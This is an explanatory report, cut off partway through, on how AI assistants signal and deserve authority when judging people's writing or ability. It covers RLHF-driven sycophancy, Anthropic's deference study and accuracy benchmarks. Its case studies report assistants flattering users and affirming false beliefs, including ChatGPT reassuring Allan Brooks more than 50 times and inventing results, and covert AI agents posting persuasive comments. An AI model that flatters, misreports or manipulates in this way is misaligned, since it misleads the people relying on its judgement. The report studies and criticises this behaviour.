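# How much authority an AI assistant should claim when it judges a person's work or abilities

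## What does it mean for an AI to judge with authority?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to draft letters and look things up, and also to find out whether something they have made is any good. A woman who has finished a novel might paste the first chapter into an assistant and ask, "Is this good enough to send to literary agents?" After reading its long answer, she might then ask, "Do I have talent?"

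People may trust an AI's judgement before they have seen any of it. In *Can AI Be Your Beta Reader?*, the literary agent Kate McKean (2026) printed a letter from a novelist who had signed up for two writing classes that came with an AI coach. The coaches write no text but answer questions about the pages a student submits, and one is described as an "infinitely patient beta reader" (a beta reader reads a draft before publication). The novelist had not yet used the coaches, for fear of how literary agents would react, but expected better feedback from them than from most human beta readers because an expert had trained them.

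### A chapter and a person

Most of what anyone needs to judge the chapter is in the text, which the assistant has. If the dialogue is stiff or the scene starts too early, the assistant can point to the evidence there. Judging whether the chapter is "good enough to send to agents" takes somewhat more information, because that also depends on what agents are looking for and whether the rest of the book is as good.

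The question about talent is different because the assistant has one chapter and almost no information about the woman who wrote it. The same three thousand words could be a beginner's first attempt or the tenth rewrite by someone with twenty years of practice and a good editor, and each case would support a quite different conclusion about the writer. "Talent" is also ambiguous, since it can mean present skill, how fast a person improves, or how good they could eventually become. One chapter gives some evidence of present skill but almost none of improvement, which takes at least two pieces of work from different times to judge.

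A judgement about a person's ability needs more evidence than a judgement about a piece of work, and usually has less. Elbow (1993), in *Ranking, Evaluating, Liking*, considered course grades more trustworthy than grades on single papers because they rest on many performances over many weeks, and he recommended portfolios for the same reason. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its test messages for AI assistants, which have separate categories for things users have produced and things users believe about themselves. An assistant that had seen five years of a person's drafts, though, would have some basis for judging that person's ability.

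### Claimed, attributed and warranted authority

Philosophers distinguish authority on what to believe from authority on what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls the first theoretical and the second practical. A doctor's diagnosis is theoretical because it is a reason to adopt a belief, whereas a practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. An assistant's opinion of a chapter is like the diagnosis, although "send it" and "give up" are closer to directives. The entry quotes Robert Paul Wolff on practical authority: "To claim authority is to claim the right to be obeyed." By analogy, an assistant that claimed authority when judging a manuscript would be claiming the right to be believed by the writer.

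Claiming such a right is one thing and having it is another. On a widely held view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* sets out, a state can claim the right to rule and find enough people who go along with the claim, and still lack legitimacy. The claim, the acceptance and the entitlement are three separate facts. They have counterparts in the novelist's case:

- Claimed authority is how much right to settle the question the assistant's wording, tone and format convey.
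- Attributed authority is how much weight the writer in fact gives the judgement.
- Warranted authority is how much weight the judgement deserves, given how accurate such judgements are.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk in turns. Epistemic stance is how certain a speaker sounds, and epistemic status is whether the speaker has the right or the access to know. Stance is close to claimed authority. Status is close to warranted authority, but it includes entitlement as well as accuracy. Entitlement matters for the question about talent because the woman has lived with her own writing for years. An AI that makes a flat pronouncement on her gifts is judging something she may well regard as hers to know.

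Warranted authority also depends on who is asking and about what. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, on which someone is an authority for a particular person, domain, time and goal. The person must correctly believe that the authority can and will help, and the authority must be in a substantially better position to know. An assistant could meet that standard when a first-time novelist asks about a chapter's punctuation, but not when her copy-editor asks the same question or when the novelist asks about her prospects.

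Claimed, warranted and attributed authority can vary independently. Suppose an assistant tells the writer of a competent but dull chapter, "This is a 9 out of 10. You have a rare gift." The assistant claims high authority for a judgement that deserves little weight. If the writer laughs and closes the window, attributed authority is low too and no harm follows. If the assistant instead offers its view as one impression among many and mentions that the opening seems slow, and she gives up on the manuscript, claimed authority is low and attributed authority is very high. If the chapter slips from one character's point of view into another's halfway down page three, the assistant's warranted authority on that point is high because it can quote the sentence and anybody can check it. The assistant may still obscure the point with remarks about how subjective writing is, or state it plainly to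 a writer who ignores whatever a machine tells her.

An assistant can err by claiming more authority than its judgement warrants or by claiming less. Overclaiming is the more familiar fault. Underclaiming can take the form of false modesty, where the assistant gives a sound judgement and then disowns it, or evasion, where it gives no judgement at all. Underclaiming can look like humility, but a writer may then send a chapter to agents with a mistake that the assistant could have helped them fix.

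*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. One of its examples is a system that sorts cases into two classes and is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If its mistakes follow a pattern the user can see, the user can still rely on it for the cases it gets right. On this account, trust in a system's correctness depends less on its average accuracy than on whether the user can tell the good cases from the bad. If an assistant uses the same tone to point out a point-of-view slip in a story and to judge the writer's talent, she can't tell which judgment is more reliable, however accurate the assistant is on average.

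### What makes a reply sound authoritative

An AI assistant claims authority most plainly when it states a judgment as fact. "The opening doesn't work" is a stronger claim than "the opening didn't hold my attention", which only reports a reaction. A numerical score is stronger still, because a 7.5 implies a scale precise enough to distinguish it from a 7. Expert vocabulary ("the inciting incident arrives late") suggests training in the craft. A ranking such as "stronger than most debut manuscripts" implies that somebody has made the comparison, though the reply usually doesn't indicate which manuscripts or how many. Length and fluency are less obvious signals, but eight well-written paragraphs look like the product of a careful reading whether or not they are.

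Some systems also display their intermediate steps, or a summary of them, before the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such displays encourage people to see a reasoning mind, although the displayed steps may not match the process that produced the output. In this account, the displays make the system look like something one could defer to. Whether a person does defer also depends on whether they believe the system knows better than they do. The paper also warns against concluding from good performance on a narrow task that a system is competent in general. A person would make this mistake if they trusted a system to judge whether they are a writer because it caught their comma splices.

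An AI can also claim authority through explicit appeals. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of persuasive comments that covert AI agents posted in online discussions, sorts these appeals into six types: credentials, personal experience, institutional position, the norms of the forum, outside sources, and what people in general supposedly think. An AI judging a manuscript can easily make several of them. For example, if it says "Literary agents reject openings like this," it appeals to the beliefs of a whole profession, and the writer has no way to check the claim.

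An AI can claim authority even when it agrees with someone. Heritage and Raymond (2005), in *The terms of agreement*, studied how people who share an assessment still negotiate whose view carries more authority. If a novelist writes that her opening drags and the AI begins its reply with "Exactly right", it is acting as if its role were to grade her answer.

Hedges such as "I think" or "this may be" weaken a claim and make a judgment sound less authoritative, but they may or may not reflect real uncertainty. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), a paper on how language models express doubt, separates markers that tie a claim to identifiable evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds like doubt but has no basis. "I have only seen one chapter, so I can't judge the pacing of the book" is tied to evidence, while ending every reply with "Of course, I could be wrong" is performed hesitancy.

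All these signals matter more when the person can't check the result. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. Its owner compares the prediction with the clock and soon learns how far to believe it. The novelist can't check the assistant's judgment so quickly, because agents may take months to reply and may reject the book without giving a reason.

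### Verdict, opinion, diagnosis, prediction

An AI can give at least four kinds of answer when a writer asks, "Is this good enough to send to agents?" It can give a verdict ("Yes, it's ready") or an opinion ("I enjoyed it, though I prefer quieter openings"). It can also diagnose faults ("The point of view slips on page three and the first conflict comes on page nine") or predict how readers will react ("Many agents will stop reading before page nine").

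An assessment becomes a verdict when someone treats it as settling the matter. Lange distinguishes two views of how people should defer to AI. On the first, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons for believing something. On the second, which Lange prefers, the user should weigh the output alongside those reasons. Suppose an AI tells a writer that her draft is ready. She has received a verdict if she lets that replace her own judgment, but a piece of evidence if she considers it along with her sister's boredom and her own doubts about chapter two. The AI's wording can encourage either response, but the reader decides how to treat the assessment.

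Elbow made a similar distinction in the classroom between ranking, which sums up a performance or a person in a single number, and evaluating, which points out the strengths and weaknesses of different features. Elbow called grades "single number verdicts" and objected that they show how much a reader approves but not what the reader approves of. Elbow also thought that more readers would agree with separate statements about structure, clarity or tone than with any overall score. If so, a judge can justifiably claim more authority for a diagnosis than for a verdict on the same chapter. The writer can also check a diagnosis against the text.

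A prediction can also be checked, but only later and against other people's behaviour. An opinion hardly needs checking, but its value depends on whose opinion it is. A writer who knows a friend's tastes can allow for them when the friend dislikes a chapter, but she learns much less when an assistant says "I enjoyed it".

Schools have long treated these things as one. In the blog post *CONTINUATION*, Wolff (2023) complains that the word "grading" covers three different activities, critique, accreditation and ranking. The novelist's question is on its face a request for accreditation, a yes or no on whether she may proceed, but critique may be more useful to her. Jacovi and Miller hold that it makes sense to talk about trusting an AI only after specifying what it is trusted to do. A person can have good reason to trust an assistant to find faults but no good reason to trust it to predict what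 literary agents will want.

### Ratings, sycophancy and calibration

An assistant's way of judging comes largely from its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, each response is rated, and the developers adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users click in ChatGPT.

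Where the signal comes from human preferences, raters typically compare two answers and pick the better one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). A separate model learns a score r for each answer, such that the difference between two scores reproduces the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

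Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the idealised version, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. The developers use β to set how strongly training favours high-scoring answers.

Suppose a model can give only two replies to a weak chapter, one warm and one frank, and gives them equally often before training. Raters prefer the warm one 60 percent of the time, so the scores differ by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. With β at 1, the trained model gives the warm reply 60 percent of the time. With β at 5, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, or roughly 7.6 to 1, and the model gives the warm reply about 88 percent of the time, which is a much stronger preference than the raters had and one that nobody asked for.

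The timing of ratings makes matters worse. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. A novelist who clicks the thumbs-up does it minutes after reading the praise, long before any agent has answered her. But human ratings are only part of the explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine them alongside two other possible sources of pressure to agree: the scoring instructions that developers give to automated graders, and the information about a user that an assistant receives with the question.

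The resulting fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues define it narrowly, as affirming a user's stance even when that conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement, and note that other researchers include praise beyond what the content merits. The wider definition is the relevant one when someone shows a model her work. Anthropic tests its Claude models for sycophancy partly by asking whether they "give praise proportional to the merit of ideas" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that agreement is the desired response when the user is right. Likewise, high praise for an excellent chapter is accurate.

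Not all excessive praise is sycophancy. Assistants tend to overpraise, but an assistant might overrate a chapter because it judges fiction badly. One way to tell the two apart is to submit the same chapter as a stranger's work. If the praise shrinks, the assistant was responding to the author's hopes. Developers have written rules on such behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one set.

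A judge is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, whether or not it praises the work. Suppose an assistant tells each of a hundred novelists that they have a 70 percent chance of hearing back from at least one agent. If about seventy of them do, its confidence was calibrated. If thirty do, it was overconfident, even if it phrased the estimate politely. A calibrated judge can still be of little use. If it gave every novelist the average chance of success, it would be calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't distinguish a good chapter from a bad one.

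The test also needs an outcome that can be counted. A forecast that an agent will reply can be right or wrong, because the agent either replies or doesn't. "You have talent" has no date or agreed event that would show it to be false. Until someone specifies what would make it right, a stated confidence of 90 percent in it can't be checked against results.

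## How often do people treat an assistant's assessment as final, and why?

People seldom tell an assistant outright that its judgement outranks their own. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, they did so in roughly six of every thousand. Unstated acceptance is much harder to count. A novelist who believes an assistant when it calls her chapter ready may send the chapter off without replying, so the conversation won't show that she took the answer as final.

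### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They randomly sampled conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. No researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those of little relevance, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several scales and described what the user and the assistant had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

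One scale measured what the researchers call "authority projection", in which users grant authority to the AI. This report calls that attributed authority, and the scale captures it only when people put it into words. The example phrases below come from the rating instructions, and the rates come from Anthropic's published summary.

| Level | How the user treats the assistant | Example phrase | Share of conversations |
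|---|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer | "That's an interesting take, but I disagree" | Nearly all |
| Mild | As an authority on particular subjects | "you're the expert on this" | About 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | As a better judge than the user, regularly | "you know better than me" | About 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a sovereign, parental or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | About 1 in 3,900 |

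About 1 conversation in 164 falls into the three upper levels, and almost all of those are mild. Severe cases unexpectedly outnumber moderate ones, probably because the severe level captures a different kind of conversation. Its clusters include users who call the AI "Master" or "Daddy" and ask permission to go to sleep, some of them in role-play. In the 539 conversations that the researchers sorted by role, users most often cast the AI as an expert, mentor or adviser. The rater included the second largest group by mistake, because those users had made the AI call *them* master. A novelist who trusts an assistant's view of her chapter would be rated mild at most.

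The measurement is also least reliable at the mild level. The researchers compared the model's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 percent of the time. An error of one level is enough to turn "none" into "mild", and if the model had made that error in about one in thirteen of the conversations it rated, those errors would account for every mild case. Agreement was better than average for authority projection, so the error is probably smaller than that, but "six in a thousand" is still a rough figure.

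The researchers also looked for signs that a conversation had already changed what someone believed or did. A user might write "you've opened my eyes" and end a relationship, or send a message that Claude had drafted and then regret it. Signs of an adopted false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of an action against the person's own values in 0.018 percent. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, these signs were more common when authority projection was higher. Of the four risk factors, authority projection and emotional attachment were most strongly linked to distortions that people acted on.

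That fits the idea that people act on judgements they defer to, but doesn't establish it. The same model rated both things from the same transcript, and an effusive user gives it more evidence of both. Some users may also have begun to defer only after the AI had persuaded them.

The distorted beliefs were most commonly about what other people think and feel, but they were also often about the users' own "self-concept, identity, and ability". The assistant usually distorted beliefs through flattering agreement, and next most often through false precision, giving exact answers to questions nobody can answer. In one cluster, the assistant used words like "GENIUS" and "PhD-LEVEL" in replies to users who believed they had made scientific breakthroughs. Over 15 to 60 exchanges, these users went from uncertainty to comparing their work with Einstein's. In another cluster, users described themselves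 as prophets, time-travellers or divine incarnations, and took each confirmation from the AI as independent proof.

### What the study could not count

Sharma and colleagues did not count how often people asked Claude to judge an essay, a picture or a proof, or how often they accepted the answer. Their instructions for authority projection require the user to say explicitly that the AI knows better. A user who asks for help with a decision twenty times and never says this does not qualify, so a writer who submits every chapter for approval and obeys every reply without saying so would score "none".

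Other parts of the instructions also tend to put judgements of work low on the scales. They list feedback on creative work as low-stakes, alongside entertainment choices, and assessments of a person's capabilities as medium-stakes. Bad advice on creative decisions doesn't count as a distortion of reality. The instructions are inconsistent about ability. They exclude "Am I smart?" from the scale for value judgements, but their examples of mild cases on that scale include a user who asks "So am I a genius? Yes or no?" and gets a score of 94 out of 100.

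This makes the low rates in the most relevant subjects hard to interpret. Creative arts came up in about 14 percent of conversations and education or career in about 38 percent. The rate of moderate or severe potential for distortion was below 1 percent in both, compared with 8 or 9 percent for relationships and lifestyle. Some of the gap must be real, since less is at stake in a question about a cover letter than in one about a marriage. But the rater was also told to treat creative feedback as minor, which would lower the rate for creative arts.

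The rate also depends on which conversations are counted. About 40 percent concerned software, where people rarely have reason to defer to a verdict on their talent. If one conversation in twenty asked for an assessment of someone's work or ability, and all the deference occurred in those, the rate among them would be about 12 percent. Nobody can tell from these data whether the true share is higher or lower.

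The researchers saw each transcript in isolation, so they could not tell whether a writer later asked her sister's opinion, or whether ten of the deferential conversations came from one person. Their sample also covers only Claude, and two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. They add that deference isn't harmful in itself, since patients rightly treat doctors as authorities. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, though a change in who leaves ratings could explain part of the rise.

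### Allan Brooks and his fifty reality checks

People can defer to an assistant while doubting it. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a New York Times article from August 2025 reprinted by DT Next, is about Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto. The journalists worked from his full ChatGPT history, which was more than 3,000 pages long.

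Brooks's exchange began in May 2025, when his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within hours it was calling his vague idea about numbers and time "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical and asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

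Over three weeks and 300 hours with ChatGPT, Brooks came to believe he had found a formula that could break the encryption behind the world's payments. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. These answers were not independent opinions, though 50 in agreement may feel like a great deal of evidence. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who reviewed the transcript, calls chatbots "improv machines" because they base each reply on the conversation so far. By the time Brooks asked whether the discovery was real, the conversation was already a story about a great discovery. ChatGPT could also draw on his earlier chats, so opening a new one did not guarantee a fresh assessment.

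Brooks did consult other people. His friends were enthusiastic but knew no more mathematics than he did. His older brother told him to snap out of it, but by then Brooks trusted the chatbot more than he trusted his brother, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). He wrote to security agencies and cryptographers, and almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were too serious for a reply.

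Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally helped Brooks see that his discovery wasn't real, though not at the first attempt. Milton reports that Gemini had earlier told Brooks that if his theory held up, it "wouldn't just be genius". He later realised that his prompts had been leading. On 24 May, after more experts had ignored him, he opened a new Gemini chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he passed each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT conceded.

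Gemini was probably not a much better judge of mathematics than ChatGPT. When the Times journalists gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had. The neutral question and the fresh start seem to have mattered more than the change of model. However, researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found different levels of risk among five chatbots when they had a simulated delusional user talk to each one, 404 Media reported in 2026.

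Brooks's case is extreme, and it reached the newspaper because he had posted about it on Reddit. He is now suing OpenAI. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. He belongs to a support group for people with similar experiences, and the cluster of supposed scientific breakthroughs in the Claude data suggests that milder cases occur with Claude as well as ChatGPT. Neither source includes an estimate of how common such cases are.

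### Why people defer

Experiments on advice offer one explanation that doesn't depend on flattery: people may give advice more weight simply because it comes from a machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise. They measured the influence of the advice as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

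Someone who first guesses 143, sees advice of 163 and moves to 153 has given the advice a weight of 50 percent. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and 100 percent means they replaced their own estimate with it.

In a set of experiments, people relied more on the same advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates. When 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, the advice counted for 45 percent of their final estimates under the algorithm label and 30 percent under the human one. It counted for 37 and 21 percent in forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38 and 26 percent in guesses about whether one stranger would find another attractive. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the results of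 the dating experiment, and on average they expected people to rely more on the advice labeled as human.

Even when advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, people moved less than halfway towards it on average, so they were far from treating it as final. The researchers considered this too little, since an average of many guesses usually beats a single one. People's preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. When asked whose estimate should determine their bonus, 88 percent chose a statistical model over another participant, but only 66 percent chose it over themselves. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave little weight to advice from any source, and their accuracy suffered.

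If people treat assessments of their writing the way they treat advice on guessing a stranger's weight, a beginner will defer more than an established novelist, despite being less able to recognise a bad judgement. But a stranger's weight has a correct answer and doesn't reflect on the person guessing. A novelist has hopes for her chapter, which may lead her to accept praise readily and argue with criticism.

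Machine advice may appeal to people partly because it seems neutral. When Logg and colleagues asked people to define an algorithm, 42 percent described mathematics or a calculation and another 26 percent a step-by-step procedure. Someone who thinks of an algorithm this way may expect its judgement to be free of moods, rivalries and favours. A friend reading a draft chapter wants to keep the friendship, whereas the assistant has no obvious reason to be kind. Sharma and colleagues' summary of deferential users includes the phrase "you're my neutral point". But a chatbot trained on people's ratings may be no more impartial than the friend.

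Fluent presentation adds to the effect. Terence Tao, a mathematician the Times asked about Brooks's formulas, observed that chatbots produce long, polished replies, often in numbered lists that look rigorous. People without the right training have to judge such replies mostly by their form. Brooks could not tell when ChatGPT had stopped running real tests and started inventing results, though a trained reader would have noticed that it used technical terms loosely.

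An assistant is also available when nobody else is. It answered Brooks at midnight, while the experts he wrote to mostly never replied. Human feedback is scarce even where an institution is supposed to provide it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes a German teacher-training programme in which students prepare several lessons during a four-week placement but typically get written feedback only once, because the staff lack time. If an assistant is the only reader of a person's work, the person has no other opinion to compare with its assessment and may end up relying on it without any special faith in AI.

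An assistant's constant availability also makes it easy to ask again. Some users in the Claude data reworded the same question for as many as 200 exchanges, with phrases like "are you sure?" and "just one more question". Like Brooks, they got every answer from the same assistant, even though their repeated questions looked like doubt.

Privacy probably matters too, since showing weak work to a teacher or an agent can be embarrassing. Jacobsen and colleagues cite research suggesting that hierarchy discourages students from asking for further explanation, and one group of Claude users wrote things like "I can't tell any real person this". When people show their work only to an assistant, nobody else hears its assessment, so nobody else can disagree with it.

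People might still learn to distrust an assistant that judges badly, but they would need to catch it being wrong. In earlier experiments that Logg and colleagues discuss, people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. A writer waiting to hear from agents rarely gets the chance to see the assistant's mistakes. User ratings of Claude show a similar pattern. People gave fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they had acted against their own values, and they often expressed regret. They gave more than average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because most of them still believed it.

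### Evidence that people discount AI feedback

Much other research finds that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms, particularly on matters of taste. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that consumers generally hesitate to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. Studies that Logg and colleagues review found that people relied more on friends than on recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes. People can also hold a machine to a stricter standard than themselves. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. A writer makes the same mistake if she dismisses an assistant's notes for being worse than a top editor's when her only alternative is no notes.

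Students are somewhat wary of AI feedback. According to research that Jacobsen and colleagues cite, only about half of university students use AI for feedback, and only half of school pupils act on the AI feedback they receive. University students like that AI feedback is clear and easy to get, but they think teachers have more expertise and authority. In an experiment by Mertens and colleagues (2025), teachers read AI-written feedback under randomly assigned labels. They rated it as less credible, useful and fair when it was labeled as an AI's, and 73 percent preferred the version with a teacher's name on it. However, another study found more trust in AI feedback than in teachers' feedback.

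Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether such attitudes change what people do. They gave 273 trainee teachers a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson and one of 30 feedback messages on it. Experts, fellow students and a language model had each written ten of the messages, and participants did not know who had written theirs. They guessed the source, rated the feedback and revised the goal.

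Participants were little better than chance at guessing who had written each message. They correctly identified 46 percent of the students' messages, 40 percent of the experts' and 36 percent of the AI's, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Their guesses were related to a message's length rather than its quality. They rated the AI's feedback more highly when they wrongly believed that a human had written it, and whether they thought that human was an expert or a fellow student made no difference. That suggests a preference for people over machines more than respect for expertise. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs, so participants may also have concluded that a person wrote a message because they liked it. The experiment by Mertens and colleagues labelled messages at random, so it is better evidence that the label itself lowers ratings.

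The source the trainees had imagined made no detectable difference to how they revised the learning goal. They used 52 percent of the AI's suggestions, the highest share for any source, though only the quality of the feedback predicted how much they used. The task made good judgement easier, since the goal was not their own work and they could check each suggestion against a single sentence. Still, people's opinion of AI feedback is evidently a poor guide to how they use it. For example, a writer who insists that she doesn't take a chatbot's opinion seriously may still cut a scene it criticised.

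## How accurate are an assistant's judgements, and which way do they err?

Assistants judge some kinds of work much better than others, so no single accuracy figure covers them all. They do best on proofs and code, where any trained person can confirm a mistake. On fiction and research proposals, their comments on details are usually sensible, but they are poor at telling good work from bad. One chat gives them little basis for judging anyone's ability. They tend to be too generous when they talk to the person who made the work.

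Human experts also agree less as work becomes harder to check, which limits what "accurate" can mean. A common standard is the pooled rating of a reference panel, a group of qualified people who judge the work blind. If two panel members prefer the same essay in 80 percent of pairs, an assistant that agrees with them equally often is about as good as another member. If they agree in only 55 percent of pairs, there is hardly a right answer for the assistant to find.

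### Proofs and code

Software can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so the proof passes or fails without anyone's judgement. But most people who show an assistant a proof have written it in ordinary sentences, so the assistant has to judge it by reading.

In early 2025 assistants judged work badly. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared the marks that human judges and models gave to the same set of model-written answers to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The models' marks were up to 20 times as high as the human judges', partly because most of the answers deserved almost no marks.

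Results were much better a few months later. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025) contains human marks on more than 5,000 proofs written by AI models. The best model tested as a marker agreed with people on whether a proof was correct about 85 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another about 90 percent of the time. Models have since become far stronger at mathematics, so that gap has probably narrowed or closed.

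Assistants can still err in the user's favour when the user starts from a false belief. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered competition problems to make their statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best performer, accepted the false statement 29 percent of the time. Allan Brooks similarly presented his formulas to ChatGPT as discoveries that needed working out.

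In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. A programmer can catch such a false alarm in a few minutes by testing the code, but a novelist wrongly told that a chapter is dull could spend a week rewriting it and has no test that would reveal the mistake.

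### School essays

Schools have marking guides and trained raters, so it is fairly easy to compare an assistant's scores with human ones. In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 essays by American students on a six-point scale. Given instructions but no marked examples, the model scored the essays about 0.9 points lower on average than the human raters did.

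A model that later became notorious for flattery marked students more harshly than human markers did. The setting probably explains much of this, since the model was marking anonymous essays against a guide, with no author hoping for good news. The same model might have given a much warmer answer to a student who pasted in her own essay and asked whether it was good. If severity depends this much on how someone asks, adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

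Trained human raters commonly differ by a point on scales like this one, so the difference between a 4 and a 5 means little, whether a person or an assistant gives the score. Scoring is also a separate skill from commenting, so an assistant that scores unreliably may still write useful comments.

### Research ideas

It may take a year of research to find out whether a research proposal works, and sometimes the answer is still unclear then. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals in answer to set questions. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals alone from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

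The researchers' estimated agreement before the discussions was 53 percent, hardly better than chance. It rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Some disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and they estimated human agreement on those pairs at 77 percent.

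Claude Fable 5, the best model, picked the researchers' favourite in 60 percent of the pairs. That is a little over a third of the way from chance to the human figure, and even this may flatter it. When a model guesses at random on 92 pairs, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052, or about 5 percentage points

If twenty models guessed independently, the luckiest would score about 60 percent on average. Almost every model tested scored within two standard errors of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

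A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Both might well do better with more effort. But many people use an assistant this way, pasting in an idea and reading the first reply.

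Other tests also have trouble establishing the right answer. *TastyBench* asked models to predict from summaries which papers would gain citations fastest. The models were "quite bad" at it, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of a good project. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from submitted papers. Reviewers can also be inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference sent some of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed about 23 percent of them.

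Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open research problems and let them design experiments. A separate AI agent ran each experiment, and the model saw the result before designing the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task, though the 95 percent range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. So a model can be good at research but bad at judging a proposal on paper, where it sees no results that could correct a poor first guess. Judging a novelist's chapter is more like judging a proposal than doing research.

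### Fiction

In the most detailed test on stories, *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) checked whether models could find faults planted in 326 short stories. They made three damaged versions of each story. In one they deleted a random sentence, and in another they swapped two neighbouring sentences. For the third, they used software to translate the story into German and back ten times, which produced odd wording and confused pronouns. With the originals, that made about 1,300 stories.

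Eight models gave feedback on every story in response to four prompts, with and without worked examples. This produced more than 83,000 pieces of feedback. Each prompt told the model to write "The text is perfect as-is" if it saw no problems. Three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback, after writing their own comments on the story.

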